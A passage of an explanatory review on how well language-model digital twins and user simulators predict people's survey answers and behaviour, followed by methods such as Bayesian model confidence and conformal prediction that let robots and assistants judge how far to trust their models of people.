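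The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a test of synthetic surveys in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly. A digital twin is a language model given data about a real individual and asked to answer as that person would. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

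A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the overall average right. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other approve of a policy. A model that predicts 90% and 10% is off by 30 points for each group but exactly right for the population, at 50%. The survey firm Verasight found something similar. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the estimates in its first test came within four points of the human figures on frequently asked political questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. Some of the subgroup error may come from noise in the small human samples rather than from the model.

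Testing models on familiar questions also overstates their accuracy. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report, by Morris, Leff and Enns, tested a system called THESEUS that followed popular industry methods. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, two questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, whereas in a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut random sampling error by about two-thirds. The report attributes this to the model itself, which stays the same however many people it simulates. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help either,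 and some of these changes made the answers worse.

Election predictions can be checked against how people voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, using an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, and with only 14 races, a few results could account for the gap. If the figures are right, the synthetic polls were worse than real ones but not useless, in races where plenty of public information about the likely result was available.

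### Individual people

Developers of digital twins hope that a model with enough information about someone will give that person's answer rather than the typical one. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The researchers used existing data from over 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to common biases. To make each twin, they put the person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt of GPT-4.1.

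They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which they had registered in advance, and put identical questions to the twins. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers also tested models that knew less about the person:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
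|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is measured the same way as in the invented example. Almost nine-tenths of the twins' accuracy advantage over random answers came from the language model's general knowledge of how people respond. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra data clearly helped on correlation, where the full twins scored about a third higher than the demographic ones. Their correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but 0.197 is still low. If answers followed a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

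Results differed widely between questions. For one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins got better at predicting who felt more in control than others, but their predicted ratings were only slightly closer to the ones people gave. Twins did relatively well on cognitive tasks and personality, and worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable. They were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

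The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was closer to that of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. This fits with Pew's finding of exaggerated group differences, because a model can overstate the differences between Republicans and Democrats while understating the differences within each party.

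Some of the twins' errors were consistently in one direction, which matters more than random errors for a system choosing actions. Compared with the people they represented, twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also rated others as fairer and more trustworthy, and tended to answer correctly factual questions that people got wrong. An agent that relied on such twins to predict whether its user would accept an automated decision could overestimate how likely the user was to accept it.

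Peng and colleagues tried to improve the results with other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best, raising the average correlation to 0.232. The newer and more capable models had no advantage in this test. Developers have since released much stronger models, and one of them may do better.

### Why more information adds so little

There are two obvious explanations for the low correlation. People may answer so inconsistently that nobody could predict them, or the twins may be missing something stable. Ahn and colleagues separated the two by using questions that the same people had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. They treat the answer of person $p$ to question $i$ as a sum:

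$$z_{pi} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, and $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. $b_{pi}$ is how the person's response to this particular question differs from that tendency, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Someone who is easygoing about most things but can't stand other people touching the diary would have a strongly negative $b_{pi}$ for the question about moving meetings.

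Of the variation around the average answers, 54.8% came from people's stable responses to particular questions, 6.4% from their general tendencies, and 38.8% from noise. Most of the differences between people were therefore predictable in principle. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the particular responses. The person's own answer from a few weeks earlier recovered 58% of the particular responses.

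A general profile of a person helps predict their answer to a particular question only if it contains something related. The twins captured 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 others, although people's own stable responses were about equally strong in both sets. The profiles also contained some information that the twins didn't use. Ridge regression, a simple statistical model, explained 9% of the variation in the 19 studies from the same profiles, while the best twins explained 4.4%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question which parts of a profile mattered.

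Training the language model on human answers did not solve the problem. In the 19 studies, it widened the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of variation that the twins captured through particular responses fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, and their averages became less accurate. The trained model had become more like Model B, producing a realistic variety of answers but assigning them to the wrong people. In a separate collection of 210 experiments, a model trained on 170 of them explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those 170 and 0.7% in the other 40. An ordinary model without that training explained 1.8% in the same 40.

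Ahn and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the earlier papers. They predicted each person's answer from the average of other people's answers to the same question, as Model A does. This beat the language models in all four datasets they examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The result suggests that twins are weak models of individuals, but a system can use the averaging method only if somebody has already asked real people the question. When an assistant considers an action that nobody has tried, it has no such average, but a language model can still offer a guess. Across 133 questions in the 19 studies, the model's average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ones.

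### How a model can score 85% and still miss the person

The most widely cited favourable result is from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024). They gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, as each of them would. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. For instance, if people repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its score is 68/80, or 85%.

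Dividing by people's own consistency is a fair way to allow for noise, but a system still gets credit for knowing the typical answer. The twins that Peng and colleagues later used had scored even higher, 88%, in their first test. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. The same twins could therefore have an excellent score on one measure and a correlation of about 0.20 on another without either study being wrong.

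Park and colleagues reported a high correlation too, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Some statements are more popular than others with almost everyone, so a model that predicts which ones are popular will get a high correlation even if it gives the same answers for everybody. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which removes that advantage.

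The interview agents still did well in the original tests, where they beat agents given only a person's demographics by 14 points, a far larger gain than questionnaire answers produced in the 19 later studies. A two-hour conversation may well reveal more specific attitudes than a personality test does. But the interviews may also have covered subjects in the survey, and Peng and colleagues note that nobody outside the project can tell how much they overlapped with the test questions, because the data are not public. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, have since tried a similar method with 996 Americans, in some cases giving the model verbatim interviews. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports their conclusion that simulated surveys suit exploratory work and should not replace measurement.

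A person's answer to one question may not reveal much about their answer to the next, and models may misjudge how the two are related. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes, measuring how strongly the attitudes went together as well as how common each one was. A model could match the popularity of every attitude and still be wrong about how likely a person who holds one is to hold another, which is the kind of inference a digital twin has to make from a profile.

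### Effects of an intervention

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to different messages or situations, so the difference in their responses shows the effect of those messages or situations. A language model that could predict the results of experiments would provide some of the information that ordinary records lack.

Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects in more than 100,000 people. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was at least as high for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the model can't simply have been repeating results from its training data.

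This measure also compares average effects, so it doesn't show which people responded to a message. Predicted effects can also correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size, and Peng and colleagues note that language models tend to overestimate experimental effects. An overestimate could reverse the diary assistant's decision. Suppose that explaining the reason for a change raises the chance that the user welcomes it from 80% to 82%, but a model predicts a rise to 86%. The model is right that explaining helps, but rescheduling is worthwhile only above 83.3%. The assistant would therefore reschedule, expecting to gain 1.6 points on average, but would lose 0.8 on average.

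Digital twins have done less well with experiments. In their first test, they reproduced only about half of the effects found in people. Peng and colleagues later compared familiar experiments with new ones. Their twins strongly showed the default effect, a tendency to stay with the option already selected, in a classic experiment that psychologists have described many times. They did not show it in a new version of that experiment. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

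Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins were repeating accounts of the classic experiment from their training data. Hewitt and colleagues' unpublished experiments show that memory can't fully explain a model's successes. The two findings are compatible if language models are generally good at judging which messages persuade people, but worse at predicting the less rational habits people show when choosing between options. This is only a plausible reading, because the tests differ in many other ways, including the models and the tasks.

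Another approach is to train a model directly on people's choices. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a version of Meta's Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did. Most of the evidence on synthetic respondents concerns people's opinions, while this study covers what people chose in a task, often over many rounds.

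When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, however, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because their questions were in an unfamiliar format. The tasks also differ. In a typical Centaur test, the model predicts a person's next choice after seeing their earlier choices in the same task, whereas a twin has to predict an answer in a new study from a general profile. Ahn and colleagues found that people's earlier answers are far more informative than their profiles, which suggests that the typical Centaur test is easier.

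An assistant that works with someone every day is somewhere between the two. It can see how the user responds to small changes in their schedule, which is much better evidence of how they will respond to other small changes than any personality test.

### Live interaction

Unlike someone filling in a questionnaire, a person talking to an AI agent has to deal with the consequences. They can misunderstand the agent, lose patience, withhold a detail or give up, and a user simulator has to reproduce this over a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested how well 31 simulators do this. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase, in which a language model normally plays the customer. The study had 451 real people play the customer instead over 165 tasks, kept the agent the same, and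 compared the people with the simulators.

Their index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four concern conduct, such as how politely customers write and what they do when the agent makes a mistake. The fifth measures whether simulated customers rate the agent as people do, and the last whether the agent succeeds about as often with them. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resemble one another. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1:

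| Part of the index | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How they give information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| How they seek clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **Overall** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Writing style accounts for the largest part of the 16.7-point gap, but an agent may not need simulated customers to punctuate realistically. Other differences are more serious. Simulated customers tended to be too cooperative and to give all their details at the start. They seldom showed real uncertainty, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where a person might have objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

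The simulators also rated the conversation too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. A developer might still be able to use it to pick the better of two versions of an assistant if it overrated both equally, but its ratings would mislead a developer deciding whether an assistant was good enough to release.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 overall, slightly less than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. One possible reason is that developers train general-purpose models to be helpful and clear, and realistic customers are often neither. Specialised training did not produce the best results either. Four models trained to imitate users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model about the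 same size as three of them, scored 69.5.

The four scores for conduct compare the simulated customers with the human participants as groups, so even a simulator with perfect scores might not predict what an individual user will do. It could match how often people complain without predicting which of them would. The participants were also paid to play customers by following a set of instructions. People who stood to lose their own money or miss their own flight might have been less patient with the agent. If so, the simulators are further from real customers than the index indicates.

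## Measuring confidence in a model of people

Test scores measure how well a model predicts people on average, but a system that is about to act needs to know how far to rely on a prediction about one person at one moment. The model's own stated confidence can be worthless for this purpose. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested AI models on working out why a robot's grasp had failed. Qwen reported a confidence of 50 on every failed grasp, and Cosmos reported 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". That task involved diagnosing a machine, but a model's stated confidence about a person's reaction needs checking for the same reason.

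The quality of a confidence estimate matters because systems act on it. *CATWAY* (2026), for example, uses a language model's confidence about an instruction to decide whether to carry it out, ask about it or refuse it.

Researchers have developed two ways to base confidence in a model on how people behave. One continually estimates how well the model fits what a person is doing now. The other, conformal prediction, uses the model's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction.

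### A running estimate of fit

The running estimate, or model confidence, comes from a new interpretation of the parameter $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model. This parameter sets how reliably a person chooses the best option, so researchers usually call it the "rationality" coefficient. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* that a person can also look irrational because the robot has misunderstood the situation. Someone who swerves around coffee on the floor seems to walk at random if the robot doesn't know the coffee is there. Fisac and colleagues therefore treated $\beta$ as a measure of the model's reliability and had the robot keep estimating it.

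Their robot assumes that a person wants to reach a known place by the shortest route. A step is worth less the longer it makes the trip. Suppose a sidestep adds half a metre. When $\beta$ is 10, the model makes the sidestep about 150 times less likely than a direct step, and when $\beta$ is 0.05, it makes the two almost equally likely. The robot assigns a probability $b(\beta)$ to each of about ten values of $\beta$. After seeing the person take step $u$ from position $x$, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

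$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x; \beta')\, b(\beta')}.$$

The values of $\beta$ that made the step more likely gain probability at the expense of the others.

Suppose $\beta$ can take only two values. The trusted version of the model, with a high $\beta$, gives an unexpected move a 5% chance, and the distrusted version, with a low $\beta$, gives it a 50% chance. The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 on the trusted version, or odds of 9 to 1. Each unexpected move divides those odds by ten, because it is ten times as likely under the distrusted version. After two such moves, the odds are 0.09 to 1, and the probability of the distrusted version has risen from 10% to 1/1.09, or about 92%.

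| Unexpected moves so far | Trusted version | Distrusted version | Chance that the next move is unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 47% | 53% | 29% |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 46% |

The last column is the average of the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. As the robot's confidence in the model falls, its forecast spreads over more of the room and its planner leaves the person more space. The robot can make this adjustment without ever having to classify the model as wrong.

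Strict use of Bayes' rule would make the estimate slow to react after a long run of good predictions. An expected move has a 95% chance under the trusted version and 50% under the distrusted one, so each expected move multiplies the odds in favor of the trusted version by 1.9. If those odds started at 9 to 1, twenty expected moves in a row would raise them to more than 3 million to 1, and it would then take seven unexpected moves to make the distrusted version more likely. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the probabilities drift slowly back toward their starting values between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. If the robot moved them 5% of the way back each time, three unexpected moves would raise the probability of the distrusted version to about 90%, however long the person had been predictable.

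The same arithmetic could help the diary assistant. If it expects its user to accept 95% of changes but allows a 10% chance that its model is no better than a coin toss, it forecasts a 90.5% chance of acceptance. One rejection lowers that to 71%, well below the 83.3% it needs to reschedule a meeting unasked. It would still lose 50 points on the rejected change, but it would then stop rescheduling unasked, whereas the assistant that had become nearly certain of its 90% model needed five rejections to stop.

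### Tests with walkers and drivers

Fisac and colleagues tested this by recording 48 walks by 16 people and simulating a small quadcopter flying to a target while each recording played. They compared a robot that estimated $\beta$ with one that fixed it at 10, for high confidence, and one that fixed it at 0.05, for low confidence. When people walked straight to a place in the robot's model, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot that estimated $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach the target. In a third setting, people went to two places in the robot's model and then to one that wasn't in it. All three robots kept similar distances, but the one that estimated $\beta$ was several seconds faster.

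The planner rejected any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the planner uses the risk at the single riskiest moment as its estimate for the whole path. A path with ten moments at 1% each would count as 1%, although the chance of a collision somewhere along it could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to make up for it. The collision risks are also the model's own predictions, and 48 walks are too few to check a rate as low as 1%. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, so the test matched the method's assumption that people ignore the robot.

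That assumption would keep a car from joining a roundabout, since it could never count on anyone making room. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models the other driver as either a leader, who expects the robot car to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to it. The robot car estimates the driver's role and $\beta$ together, and a safety monitor uses the result to decide when to override the planner and steer away.

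A traditional monitor guards against everything the other driver could physically do, so it intervenes far too often. The one that Tian and colleagues built ignores moves that are very unlikely under the model. When $\beta$ falls, hardly any moves are that unlikely, so the monitor goes back to guarding against nearly everything. In a simulated roundabout, with 20 encounters for each type of driver, the traditional monitor had an override rate of 23.3 when the driver behaved as the model assumed, and the new one had a rate of 4.7. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant and paid no attention to the robot car, the rates were almost identical, at 42.1 and 41.7. Neither monitor allowed a collision. The new monitor therefore gave the car more freedom only when the model fitted the driver, although real distracted drivers may behave less uniformly than the simulated one.

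### Corrections that no known objective explains

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from predicting movement to inferring what people want. The robot estimates $\beta$ separately for every objective it considers. An objective that explains the person's behaviour gets a high $\beta$. If $\beta$ is low for all of them, the person probably cares about something the robot has not considered. Ordinary inference would still pick the best of the available objectives in that case.

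Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three objectives: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent as an objective, its confidence in all three was low.

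Two further tests showed how the method can fail. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that the laptop was what mattered. The method could not detect this mistake because the wrong objective explained the behaviour well. The opposite mistake occurred when the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula favoured dropping to table height at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit even though the robot had the right objective on its list. Combining all 12 demonstrations fixed this error.

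A robot that learns from corrections has less to go on, since it may have to interpret a single push. Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest equivalent, $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down, so $u$ and $u^*$ are nearly equal and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it a little by accident. Twisting is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the robot changes its objective only slightly.

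In a study with 12 new participants, the cup was sometimes too high, which the robot could represent, and sometimes tilted, which it could not. A robot that treated every push as reliable evidence about the objectives it could represent drew false conclusions about height when people tried to straighten the cup. When the cup was tilted, the robot that estimated $\beta$ learned a movement significantly closer to the one people were trying to teach, and it did equally well when the cup was merely too high. Estimating $\beta$ can help a robot detect that an objective is missing, but it does not supply that objective. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with this robot but did not rate it as significantly better at doing the task their way.

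### A warning that comes late

Confidence in a model falls only after a person does something the model didn't predict, so it helps only if there is still enough time to react. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, added a confidence estimate to Trajectron++, the neural network that failed the test by Tang and colleagues. In one of two unusual scenes they chose from real driving data, a driver at rest in the right-hand lane begins a U-turn as a simulated self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second. Trajectron++ predicted that the driver would stay put or creep forward. Once the driver started turning, confidence dropped sharply, the forecast widened, and the car detected a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line. It braked comfortably and stopped in time. Without the confidence estimate, it detected the danger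 only 10 metres before the line and crashed.

The gain was about two seconds, which was enough because the driver began to turn while the car was still far away. At that speed, the car needs 22 metres to stop even when braking as hard as it can. If the driver had pulled out when the car was 15 metres away, a drop in confidence would have come too late to prevent a crash. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned one of the method's settings by hand on the same two scenes, so the results show that the method can work, but not how often it would.

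Faster computers can shorten the delay between an unexpected move and the robot's response. Early demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people because the calculation took so long. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run the calculation on a graphics processor about 300 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Their program simulates many possible walks at once, step by step, drawing a destination and a value of $\beta$ for each according to their current probabilities. The fraction of walks that pass through a spot gives the chance that the person will be there. The program produces 125 forecasts a second, and they used it to steer a real robot among several people with different destinations.

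Updating a confidence estimate quickly does not help if the person gives no sign until it is too late. In Mountain View, the only sign that the bus would not yield was that it failed to slow down. In Tempe, the woman had been walking across the road for several seconds, so a confidence estimate would probably have fallen early if the software had kept its record of her movements.

The problem is harder for the diary assistant because, if it moves a client meeting by mistake, it gets only one piece of evidence, after the damage is done. Observing a walker yields new evidence several times a second.

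A person who moves erratically and a person with a sensible goal that the robot hasn't considered can produce the same low $\beta$, so a low value isn't enough to tell why the model fits badly. Leaving more space is reasonable in both cases, but a better model could improve the forecast only in the second.

### Sets built from past errors

Conformal prediction provides a margin of error before anything goes wrong. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Its developers run the predictor on 99 recorded walks that they did not use for training, measure the error on each, and take the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.2 metres, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres around its next prediction. This circle, called a prediction set, has at least a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian.

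A counting argument explains why. Add the next error, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 old ones. If the new walk is the same kind of case as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. In general, with $k$ old errors and an acceptable failure rate of $\delta$, the developers take the error in position

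$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight old errors and a 90% target, the formula asks for the ninth smallest of eight, so the set has to include every possible position. A 90% target needs at least nine errors and a 99% target at least 99.

The argument holds even if the predictor is poor. A program that predicts people's walking poorly will have made large errors in the past, so it gets a large circle. The method is therefore attractive for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to analyse. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) used the method to plan the path of a simulated self-driving car through an intersection full of pedestrians.

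A predicted path needs a circle for each time step. To be 90% sure that a pedestrian stays inside all the circles over 20 steps, Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed 10% failure rate equally, giving each step 0.5%. This requires at least 199 recorded walks and produces larger circles than a 10% failure rate at each step would. The circles also grow with time, because forecasts get worse further ahead. A car that committed to a whole path at the start might find no safe way through, so the planner makes a new forecast at every step.

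### What the 90% leaves out

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of all 100 errors would be the same in any order. In other words, nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this condition, but walks recorded outside an office may not be exchangeable with walks outside a school. Lindemann and colleagues must also assume that the car's own movements do not change how pedestrians behave. For the diary assistant, 99 changes that users or clients requested would not support a 90% guarantee about a change that nobody requested.

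Even when the condition holds, 90% is an average over everyone. Suppose 95% of pedestrians are adults, whom the robot predicts fairly well, and 5% are running children, whose errors are always larger than any adult's. Among 99 recorded walks, about five will be of children, and those will have the five largest errors. The 90th smallest error therefore belongs to an adult. The resulting circle contains adults almost 95% of the time but never contains children. The overall rate is still 90%, so a developer who checked only that rate would not notice the failure.

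The uneven accuracy that causes this problem already appears in language models, which make larger errors when predicting public opinion for some groups than for others. Calculating the circle for children only from past errors in predicting children would make it suitably large. But the robot would have to recognise children, and its developers would need at least nine recordings of them for a 90% target. The more finely developers divide people, the fewer past errors they have for each group, and they may have almost none for an individual user.

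The 90% is also an average over the batches of old errors that the developers might have collected. With 99 errors in a batch, the success rate for that batch is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. More recordings would narrow that range but would not help in the children's case.

### Sets of possible intentions

A prediction set can also contain intentions. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) tested this with a robot arm that helped a person sort household objects into three bins. The person had a rule in mind, such as vegetables in one bin, toys in another and orange things in the third, and the robot had to infer it from a few examples. A toy crab was easy to place, but a carrot could go with the vegetables or the orange things.

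The robot used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to score each possible intention. It kept every intention that scored above a threshold and worked out what it would do for each. If they all led to the same action, the robot took that action. For example, it wouldn't need to know whether someone was thinking of "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin. If the intentions led to different actions, the robot asked the person.

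Lidard and colleagues chose the threshold by testing candidates on 400 example cases. They wanted to be 99% sure that the set would leave out the right action in at most 25% of new cases. This guarantee is stronger than the basic method's because it allows for an unlucky batch of examples. The robot completed 76% of sorting plans correctly, compared with 58% when it always acted on its best guess, but it had to ask for help in 87% of plans. With KnowNo, an earlier conformal method, the robot did about as well and asked for help in 98%.

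The guarantee limits how often the robot is wrong, but a robot with a poor predictor can meet it only by asking for help often. Lidard and colleagues compared predictors of different accuracy in a simulation of two cars choosing between narrow hallways. The weakest predictor chose correctly 59% of the time without help and had to ask in 27% of runs to reach 86%. A better one, correct 68% of the time on its own, asked in only 4% of runs to reach 87%. The method also assumes a finite list of intentions and a person who can explain which one is right. If someone is sorting by a rule that isn't on the list, changing the threshold won't add that rule to the set.

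### Keeping the sets valid when behaviour changes

Recent research focuses on what happens when past errors stop being representative. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) vary the size of the set with conditions the system can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model, a program that produces realistic artificial data, to imitate the prediction errors that occur under different conditions. When conditions change, the system generates new errors to match and calculates a new margin from them.

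Artificial errors may not match real ones, so the system adds a second margin. If real errors are at most 0.3 metres larger than the artificial ones, adding 0.3 metres restores the guarantee. That figure is hard to know, so Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from a small amount of data collected under the new conditions or, failing that, under similar ones. They point out that without any prior knowledge, nobody can tell how far behaviour has shifted.

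The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor where a car had to avoid two other moving agents. Across ten settings, the agents behaved less and less like those in the original data. A planner with a fixed margin often violated its safety distance when it could not revise its first plan. Replanning prevented many of those violations, even in settings where the prediction sets contained the agents less often than the 90% target. With both new margins, the sets met the target in all ten settings. However, the simulated agents followed a standard collision-avoidance program, while real people can change in ways that no observable condition reveals. Generating the errors also increased the time for each planning step from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second, during which a car moving at 21 metres per second would travel about 10 metres.

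### Several models instead of one

A system can also use several models of people and average their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. The diary assistant did this with its 90% and 50% models. Averaging works well when one of the models is right but the system is unsure which.

Tian and colleagues tested what happens when none of a system's models of a person is right. They removed the confidence estimate from their safety monitor, so it only averaged over two possible roles for the other driver, leader and follower. When that driver was distracted, the cars collided in 25% of encounters, compared with none when the monitor also estimated confidence. A distracted driver is neither leading nor following, so no division of probability between those roles could produce a good forecast.

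Measuring model confidence is a kind of averaging over models, one of which is deliberately vague. The vague model, with $\beta$ close to zero, gives almost every move the same probability. Its predictions are never very good or very bad, so it gains probability when all the specific models fail. Standard Bayesian learning reserves no probability for hypotheses that nobody has thought of, and the vague model partly makes up for this. The robot can use it to decide when to leave more space, but not to predict where the person is going.

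An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Besides averaging their forecasts, a system can measure how much they disagree. Suppose three models each predict a 70% chance that a user will welcome a change. If they are right, the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. Now suppose they predict 95%, 70% and 45%. The average is still 70%, but the models clearly haven't learned the same thing about this case. For a yes-or-no reaction, the total variance divides neatly into the two parts:

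$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

In the second case, this gives 0.210 = 0.168 + 0.042, so disagreement accounts for a fifth of the total.

Disagreement between models can be seen before the system acts, so it can serve as a warning. Models that agree on familiar cases may make different predictions about an unfamiliar one. But models with the same training data and assumptions can also make the same mistakes. When Morris, Leff and Enns combined language models to predict survey answers, accuracy did not improve, as would be expected if the models had shared errors.

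The methods therefore respond differently to chance, to doubt about which model is right, and to misspecification:

| Method | Chance | Doubt about which model is right | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | Included, but hard to tell from a poor fit | Only if the system also compares specific models | Detected once the person's behaviour departs from every model |
| Conformal prediction | Included in the size of the set | Included, but not measured separately | Covered on average, if the old cases are like the new one |
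| Model averaging | Included in the forecast | Included, and reduced by new evidence | Missed |
| Ensemble disagreement | Left out | Measured directly | Detected only if the models make different mistakes |

Some systems already combine these methods. Lu and colleagues average over both destinations and values of $\beta$, so their robot's predictions account for uncertainty about where a person is going and about whether its model includes that destination at all. Combined methods are still limited by the records they use. If a diary contains only small changes, model confidence will be high, and a prediction set built from those changes will be too narrow for a large change. An ensemble might give a warning, but only if some of its models allow that the size of a change could matter.

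## When people react to the prediction or the plan

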